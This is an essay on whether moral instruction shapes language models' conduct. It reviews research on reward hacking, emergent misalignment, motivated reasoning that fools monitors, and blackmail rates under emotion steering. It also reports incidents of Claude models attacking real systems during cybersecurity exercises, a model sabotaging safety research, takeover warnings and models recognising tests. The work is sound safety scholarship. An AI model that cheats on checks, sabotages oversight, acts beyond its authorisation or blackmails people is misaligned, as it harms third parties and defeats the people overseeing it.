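Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning can also move a choice in the other direction. He had the two models that acted against their own judgments write about what was at stake before choosing. To control for the problem that *Why2Speak* identified, he also had them write a neutral restatement of the situation with the same length limit. Reasoning about the stakes reduced the probability of the wrong action by 35 percentage points in Llama-3.1 and 8 points in OLMo-3, although OLMo-3 rarely finished its reasoning within the limit.

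In OLMo-3, just naming the moral norm at the start of the restatement produced about a third of the reduction. People also often revise a judgment when someone reminds them of a principle they already accept.

Reasoning about payoffs made GPT-4o less cooperative, while reasoning about the stakes made these two models more likely to do what they had judged right, including reporting figures honestly. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that whether reasoning helps depends on what a model reasons about. A rationalist would expect this, since Kohlberg never claimed that calculating one's own advantage was moral progress.

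In nearly all these situations, though, the right action also followed a stated rule. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 264 more in which the two conflict. In each, a written procedure requires approval, but someone who isn't present will suffer a loss if the model waits for it. The model can follow the procedure, break it openly to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, who won't respond in time.

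GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, broke the rule to protect the person in 54 percent of cases when it had to answer immediately and in 25 percent after reasoning. It switched directly between breaking the rule and following it in 44 cases, 42 of them toward following it. OLMo-3 also moved toward following the rule, while Llama-3.1 moved slightly toward contacting the approver.

We might have expected a model that understood the rule's purpose to break it more often after thinking, just as many of Kohlberg's most advanced reasoners thought Heinz should steal the drug. The human author worked through ten of the cases himself and broke the rule in nine. But a developer may reasonably prefer a model that waits for approval, because a model that breaks procedures whenever it concludes that someone needs protection will sometimes be wrong about who needs it.

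## Can other training override the principles a model was taught?

After teaching a model principles, developers also train it with reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and computer tasks, where a program often scores the results. If the scoring is flawed, it may reward conduct that the principles forbid. For example, a model trained on thousands of pages about why honesty matters could then be rewarded for cheating. Getting a high score without doing the task as its designer intended is called reward hacking.

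### A task that rewards cheating

Suppose a model has to write a program that calculates nurses' overtime pay under a complicated contract. The scoring program checks the pay of five nurses and gives a reward of 1 if all five figures are right and 0 otherwise. The model can work through the contract, or it can find the five expected answers and write a program that returns them. The second program would get the full reward even though it couldn't calculate any other nurse's pay.

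Suppose a model cheats in 10 of every 100 attempts, and that honest attempts earn the reward 40 percent of the time and cheating attempts 95 percent. About 36 honest attempts and 9.5 cheating ones earn the reward, so 21 percent of the rewarded attempts are cheating. If each round of training makes the model behave as it did in its rewarded attempts, it will cheat 21 percent of the time in the next round. Now suppose that lessons about honesty had lowered the starting rate to 1 percent.

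| Rounds of training | Cheating, without the lessons | Cheating, with the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 39% | 5% |
| 4 | 78% | 24% |
| 6 | 95% | 64% |
| 8 | 99% | 91% |

In this example, the lessons delay the change by about three rounds but don't prevent it. A model that never cheated would stay honest, because training can't reward an attempt the model never makes, but cheating only rarely isn't enough to keep it honest. Better scoring would help more. If a check caught 60 percent of the cheating attempts, cheating would earn the reward only 38 percent of the time, slightly less often than honest work, so cheating would gradually decline.

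Real training is messier, but it can have the same result. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes that models often learned to exploit without being told to. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues also found that training on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating it, could make the behavior more or less common (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*).

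In the example, lessons about honesty affect only how often the model cheats at the start. In practice, they might also affect what it learns from being rewarded for cheating, just as Li and colleagues' documents affected what some models learned from conversations about cheese.

### Reasoning toward the rewarded answer

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied what happens when a model's instructions conflict with what training has rewarded. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, harmful requests and rewarded it for complying. In four other settings, they rewarded it for recommending the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff or the delayed payoff, one in each. They then put a "constitution" in the prompt that called for the opposite behavior, and had the model reason through the constitution's principles before answering.

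As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and more often twisted its principles to fit what training had rewarded. One model reasoned that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and raising awareness, which would help combat racism. The same thing happened with choices about risk and delay, so the effect doesn't depend on the rewarded conduct being harmful.

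Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, or reasoning toward a conclusion that one already favors. They note that a chain of thought can accurately record how a model reached its answer and still be biased in this way. It can also mislead a model that monitors the answers. A small monitor sometimes correctly judged that an answer violated the constitution when it read only the answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A more capable monitor made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases.

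This looks a lot like Haidt's lawyer defending a client, but the experiment's design partly caused it. In the settings about risk and delay, Howe and Carroll asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it considered the principles. When they simply told the models to follow the constitution, compliance was higher, though it still fell over training in most settings. They also ran each experiment only once, and every training example rewarded conduct that went against the constitution, whereas a real developer would be more likely to have a few bad tasks among many good ones.

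Most importantly for developers who train on principles, Howe and Carroll's models were given principles only in the prompt, after the reward training. The experiment is evidence that reward training can override later instructions, but it doesn't test whether it can override principles that a model learned earlier.

### From cheating to other misconduct

Some experiments have found that learning to cheat on coding tests made a model behave badly in general, which is much more worrying than the cheating itself.

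For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 percent of the time on selected questions, while the original model never did. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for such broad effects of narrow training in bad conduct. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

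Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes a similar effect from reinforcement learning. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When they asked it to help with research on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some tasks that involved tools.

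The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, for instance by saying that it would help them understand the tasks. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent.

The cheating and the rewards were much the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that the model also learns what kind of character would act this way. If it were only learning a habit value for cheating, permission should have mattered little. An assistant that cheats against its users' wishes breaks rules when it benefits from doing so, and might well lie or sabotage too, whereas one that cheats with permission is just following unusual instructions. Betley and colleagues' result with the security class fits this explanation. This could happen without the model understanding why cheating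 is wrong, because it could have learned from its pretraining text which kinds of conduct tend to go together.

Permission may also keep a model from learning to cheat. Anthropic describes an experiment in which a model trained on examples of cheating did not learn to cheat when the prompts requested it. But the title of *Conditional misalignment* (2026) states that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment "behind contextual triggers". A model might behave well in ordinary tests but badly when something in the situation resembles its training. Permission would then have limited the misconduct to those situations without removing it.

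Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to other misconduct, however. Other researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on coding tasks with many kinds of loopholes. Both learned to cheat, sometimes in unfamiliar tasks too, but showed almost no other new misconduct. To make cheating a stronger sign of bad character, the researchers then told a model during training that cheating was completely unacceptable. The model still cheated, but its other conduct didn't get worse, which suggests that models don't always draw conclusions about their character from breaking rules. MacDiarmid's model, unlike these, had first read documents about cheating, which might have taught it to connect cheating with bad character.

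### When later training agrees with the principles

Kutasov and colleagues got more encouraging results from training Claude with its constitution. To test whether the gains would last, they prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution. They then trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behavior. The advantage from the constitutional training persisted throughout, both in the agentic misalignment tests and in a broader assessment.

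So later rewards don't automatically erase what a model has learned from text. But these rewards favored much the same conduct as the constitution, so they didn't test whether its principles would survive rewards for conflicting conduct. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they don't claim or believe that their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking from tasks that encourage it.

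OpenAI's experiment with documents about well-behaved AI systems is a somewhat harder test, because the later training in mathematics and coding had little to do with the documents. Most of the documents' benefit disappeared after that training, but it wasn't designed to reward misconduct either. A direct test would give some copies of a model the constitutional training, train all the copies on the same tasks with loopholes, and compare how quickly they learned to cheat and how far the cheating spread.

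### Incidents on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

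Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Its conduct would be easier to excuse if it had sincerely concluded this from the evidence. But when Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described the systems as real for only 1 percent of its actions.

Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. This is like telling the girl with the wallet that its owner is rich. If the stated reason produced the decision, changing the facts should change the decision. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public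 internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. The model's belief that it was in a simulation therefore had some effect on its actions, though ordinary evidence against that belief hardly changed them.

The model also seemed inclined to continue what it had just been doing. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped it 90 percent of the time if given immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent if given three turns earlier. A principle learned long before, in training, might have trouble overriding that tendency.

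In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the attack was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran the model, further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted, however, reduced the share of runs in which the model engaged with the company's system from about 69 to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those runs it only read information. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that permission changes what a model learns from an act, and here it also affected whether the model acted.

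These incidents don't establish that rewards overrode Claude's principles. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that an action was within the letter of the rules, in roughly 2 to 4 percent of the training episodes it examined. But unlike in Howe and Carroll's experiment, the rate did not rise during training, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

Anthropic has better evidence that rewards can produce this kind of conduct. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments with known flaws, then tested it in a simplified simulation of a cyberattack that another company had reported. The model attacked an outside company in 38 percent of runs, while none of the production models Anthropic tested did so.

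Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported. During the institute's cybersecurity testing, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. This time the testers had given it internet access deliberately, not through a configuration mistake.

Serious cases seem to be rare. For the September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as severe as the four. But in most of those transcripts, the model probably had little opportunity or reason to do anything similar.

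### Christiano's warning and Anthropic's response

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, thinks the problem could become catastrophic. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people couldn't stop them. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He later put it at about 10 percent for the next year alone (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

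Christiano worries that training rewards models for getting high scores, which is not the same as helping people. In September he wrote that this could lead AI agents to seek power and undermine human control in pursuit of reward, and that recent incidents suggest the danger is no longer just theoretical (quoted in Syzov, 2026, a Ukrainian news report). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

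The experiments support the first part of this argument, since rewards can teach a model to cheat and cheating can sometimes spread. They give much less support to any particular probability of a takeover. In the four incidents it assessed, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. Christiano's example in Toronto came from testing by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent deceived a person who stood in its way. That is closer to what he fears, though the agent was still pursuing its assigned task.

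In its August post, published before the lecture, Anthropic acknowledged that flawed training tasks contribute disproportionately to misconduct, but treated them as something a developer can find and fix. In February, the company discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems. As in the overtime example, the remedy is to catch enough cheating that it is no longer worthwhile. Anthropic admits that its reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings and that some flawed tasks still get through.

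Anthropic also rewards good conduct directly. Some tasks can't be completed legitimately, and the model earns the reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with more tasks designed to teach good conduct and scored its biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. That version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the earlier checkpoint that both were trained from.

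Anthropic had early versions of such tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but it released a model trained without them. It had little evidence that the tasks worked and worried that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. Developers can therefore work against a model's principles when they choose between models according to what they expect customers to like, as well as when they train on a flawed test.

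## How far does the comparison between people and AI models hold?

Haidt's account of people suggests an argument for expecting little from moral instruction in AI models:

1. In people, one process makes moral choices and another explains them.
2. Moral instruction mainly changes the process that explains.
3. AI models resemble people in both respects.
4. So moral instruction will mainly change how models explain their choices.

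If this is right, training a model on a thousand essays about why blackmail is wrong will improve the essays it writes on the subject, but it will still blackmail people about as often as before.

In people, the processes that choose and explain are partly separate. Those who defended the reversed survey answers gave arguments that couldn't have produced their original ratings. But the processes also affect each other. A strong argument about Julie and Mark persuaded people who had time to think, and an explanation someone invents after one choice can guide the next choice.

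The claim about instruction is weaker. Ethics professors fit it fairly well, since many disapprove of eating meat and eat it anyway. But the Riverside students bought less meat after a single class, and their change of opinion seems to explain only a small part of the decrease.

A language model uses the same network to write its explanations and to choose its actions, but these could still be separate processes, because a network can contain many partly independent mechanisms, as a brain does. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), a survey by moral philosophers and computer scientists, states that models understand morality far better than they behave. It describes this gap as an opportunity, because a model that can recognize good moral reasoning could help to train one that acts on it.

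For some models, the argument's conclusion is false. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on advice about other people's dilemmas, the model almost stopped taking harmful actions in Anthropic's tests, so the training changed more than its explanations. This doesn't tell us how the model would behave in very different situations, but it does mean that at least one premise is false for models, probably the one about instruction.

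### Teaching a machine like a child

Before any machine could be taught this way, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested programming something like a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. He expected to use rewards and punishments, but thought they could be only part of the teaching because they carry so little information. Each one works like a yes-or-no answer, and it takes about 20 such answers to pick out one sentence from a million possibilities. A teacher who shares a language with the pupil can just say the sentence.

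One good reason to give models explanations as well as rewards is that a reward can fit several lessons. A model rewarded for refusing to forge a signature might learn any of three: not to forge signatures, not to deceive people, or not to do anything this user asks. A one-sentence explanation can specify which is meant. Training on that sentence adjusts the same network that produces the model's actions, so the lesson could affect its conduct.

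Turing also expected experimenters to teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Nobody can raise the same child twice, once with explanations and once without, but developers can do something close to this, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they prepared their advice dataset without its last step. Developers can also teach more material than any parent could. The 300 million tokens of documents and stories that Kutasov and colleagues used would take a person about five years to read at eight hours a day.

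Another advantage, according to Wallach's *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007), is that engineers might educate one system and copy the result. But copying also spreads mistakes. A teacher who misjudges honesty may pass the error on to 30 pupils, whose other teachers may correct it, whereas a developer who makes the same mistake may put it in every copy of the model. Turing warned that the teacher of such a machine would often know very little about what went on inside it.

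### Top-down and bottom-up

In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach discussed strategies for building machines that act as if they were moral agents. In a top-down approach, as Wallach explains it, the machine evaluates each action using an ethical theory or set of rules, such as utilitarianism or the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws for robots, which forbid harming people. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns or evolves in an environment that rewards good behavior. Wallach suggested using Piaget's and Kohlberg's theories to design a course of learning in which a machine would gradually get better at analyzing moral problems.

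Top-down and bottom-up approaches both have difficulties. Suppose a hospital robot must obey patients and prevent harm, and a patient refuses his heart medicine. A top-down designer needs a rule for this conflict, and more rules for patients who are confused or have changed their minds. A bottom-up designer can let the robot learn from cases, but someone still has to decide which responses to reward, and learning may be slow.

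Allen favored a mixture. In an interview in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), he said people can ask some moral questions before they act, but often have to return to them afterwards and hope to respond better next time. This is close to the idea of educated intuitions, and Allen thought machines were a long way from it.

Language models now combine top-down and bottom-up design in a way that these proposals didn't anticipate. A constitution sets out principles, as a top-down theory does, but a developer who trains a model on it is adding to the text the model learns from. The trained network doesn't necessarily check each action against the document, so the principles will govern its conduct only if it has learned to act on them. The developer therefore still has to find out what the model has learned, as a bottom-up designer would.

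### Learning to talk before learning to act

A small child hits, grabs and shares long before she can discuss fairness. Language models develop in nearly the opposite order. By the time developers start teaching a model how to behave, the model has already learned from sermons, court judgments and philosophy papers, so it can produce mature moral arguments before it has had to act on one.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, show how well models have learned this kind of talk. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Three leading models covered about 70 percent of these points in ordinary answers, and 84 to 89 percent when asked to write such lists themselves. Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier tests underestimated models' moral reasoning.

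This is a fairer comparison, but the results for small models make it less impressive. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81 percent of the philosophers' points in its lists but only 54 percent in its answers. If a model this small can list considerations almost as well as the best models, listing them probably takes little more than familiarity with moral writing.

A moral problem is harder to notice when nobody has pointed it out. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, compared AI models with people who weren't experts in ethics. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models generally did better than people on standard moral stories, but several did significantly worse when the important facts were mixed in with irrelevant details. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so the size of this gap may have changed.

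Haidt considers growing up among other children the most important part of a moral education, and models don't have this either. Suppose a boy tells his friend's secret. The friend ignores him for a week, other children stop confiding in him, and eventually he apologizes and they make up. He learns that betraying a secret can damage his friendships, and that he can repair them. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model typically gets a score and the episode ends.

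A model has access to descriptions of thousands of such friendships, which might partly make up for this. But the older Japanese children in Minoura's study could state American norms of friendship without feeling them, so knowing a lot about a practice isn't always enough. On the other hand, classmates also teach children to bully and to despise outsiders, and a developer can leave those lessons out.

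Finally, models may recognize when someone is testing them. Hartshorne and May's pupils and the Riverside students didn't know they were being checked. It is harder to hide a test from a model that has trained on many artificial tasks and perhaps on published accounts of the test itself. Good behavior may then show only how the model acts when it thinks it is being tested. A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Claude Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was breaking into real systems.

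### Can reasons move a mind without feelings?

Even a model that notices the right considerations might not care about them. Wallach describes a rationalist view, which he traces to the Stoics, that moral reasoning doesn't require caring. On this view, feelings and selfish desires distract people from doing right, so a computer without them could in principle be a perfect moral reasoner. It could also consider more options than a person can.

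Sentimentalists, who follow Hume in basing morality on feeling, would say that such a computer has no reason to act on its conclusions. It could work out that a plan will kill someone and not care. Psychopaths are a human example, since they can often tell right from wrong but feel little guilt. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the similar position that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation and concern for others.

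But a consideration can influence a choice without anyone feeling anything. Turing defined a reward as a signal that makes the behavior before it more likely, and noted that the definition doesn't presuppose feelings. Training could likewise make a model less likely to send a threat when doing so would hurt someone. A sentimentalist might reply that this is a kind of caring. The two sides would then disagree about what to call the model's disposition but could agree on what it will do.

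In a separate article, Wallach (2007) described people as emotional creatures whose reasoning developed later, and computers as essentially logical. Language models don't fit this contrast, because they first learn to predict text that people wrote, and people's feelings influence what they write. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this influence in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished each emotion from the others. The "afraid" pattern, for example, grew stronger as a user reported taking larger, more dangerous doses of Tylenol.

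The researchers then strengthened or weakened these patterns. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity made the model prefer that activity more. On the usual reading of the scores, if the model had chosen an activity half the time before, it would choose it about 77 percent of the time after "blissful" was strengthened, and about 15 percent of the time after "hostile" was strengthened.

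The patterns also affected conduct. According to Anthropic's summary of the research (2026), an early version of Sonnet 4.5 committed blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail, as if the model had lost some hesitation. Moderate "anger" increased blackmail too, but with strong "anger" the model revealed the executive's affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair to threaten him.

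In programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. Strengthening the pattern made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. As Haidt would expect, someone who read only that reasoning would have missed an important cause of the choice to cheat.

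These results support sentimentalists less than they may seem to. Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns that follow whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, but no lasting emotional state, and they don't claim that the model feels anything. The "desperate" pattern also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. It may therefore work by making the model treat its time and options as limited, which a rationalist could call a false premise in its reasoning.

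Developers may need to teach more than arguments. Anthropic suggests adding examples to the pretraining text of people staying composed under pressure. It warns against training models merely to hide signs of emotion, because they might learn to conceal what is influencing them.

### Measuring moral competence

A developer who changes a model's moral education needs a way to tell whether the model has improved. UAB Reporter (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* in which the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations.

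To test competence, they propose using unfamiliar cases and changing one detail at a time. The verdict on a lie should depend on whether it is part of a surprise party, but not on whether someone tells it on a Monday or a Tuesday. This is the same method as telling the girl with the wallet that its owner is rich. It has the advantage of not relying on the model's account of its own reasons, but it depends on the researchers' view of which details matter, and they acknowledge that this varies between cultures.

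Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found that few existing tests do enough of this. All but one looked at models' verdicts, and about half asked for justifications, but none tested whether the justifications were the real basis of the verdicts. Nearly all gave models situations in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

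Snoswell and colleagues recommend giving models the kind of unsorted material that an agent would encounter in practice. Suppose an AI assistant is arranging a factory manager's meetings and reads 400 emails, two of which together reveal that someone has falsified a safety inspection. A good test would check whether the model notices this without being asked about ethics. They also want researchers to stop scoring models by how often they match majority opinion, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. They would look instead for defensible verdicts, adequate reasons, consistency across similar cases, and mistakes that a reasonable person could make.

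*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to challenge each step of a model's justification, on the theory that an imitation of moral reasoning should break down under questioning. The interviews about Julie and Mark give reason for caution, because students who had reasons gave them up under pressure. A model trained on a great many arguments could also probably defend a reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

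Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, test conduct without assuming which choice is right. In one of their scenarios, an AI agent detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The researchers check four things:

- Rewording the scenario shouldn't change what the model does.
- As the leak gets worse, the model may switch from waiting to intervening, but it shouldn't switch back and forth.
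- The model should make the same choice nearly every time it faces the same situation.
- If everyone involved prefers one option and the manager permits it, the model should choose that option.

None of the nine models met these conditions in all three scenarios. In the worst case, rewording changed how often a model acted by 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues take this to suggest that it doesn't yet make sense to speak of aligning such agents with human values or intentions. But they didn't test people, and without that comparison their conclusion goes too far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet either. The conditions are also easier to meet than they look. A model that did whatever the person in charge wanted could probably pass, and Kohlberg would have placed a child who reasoned that way at Stage 1.

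Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested a different kind of consistency. If a model rates cruelty as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than disobedience, it should also rate cruelty as worse than disobedience. Otherwise no ranking of the three could explain its choices. They had five models compare violations of seven moral principles in pairs, using six sets of stories and presenting each pair in both orders.

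In 36 of the 60 sets of choices, the model's more frequent choice in each pair fit a single ranking. If a coin decided each of the 21 pairs, the results would fit some ranking only about once in 400 times. But there were just eight sets in which the model followed its ranking at least 90 percent of the time in every pair. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok's ranking almost reversed, which suggests that it was partly choosing by position.

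Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues combined all of each model's choices, four of the five appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. A developer who saw only the averages might conclude that the models shared a stable set of values.

The models in this study had to choose without reasoning first, so the study measured something like their moral intuitions. Repeating it but letting the models reason first would show whether reasoning makes their choices more consistent. Another useful study would compare copies of one model trained with and without moral explanations. If the explanations shaped the model's intuitions, the copy trained with them should be more consistent even when it answers at once.
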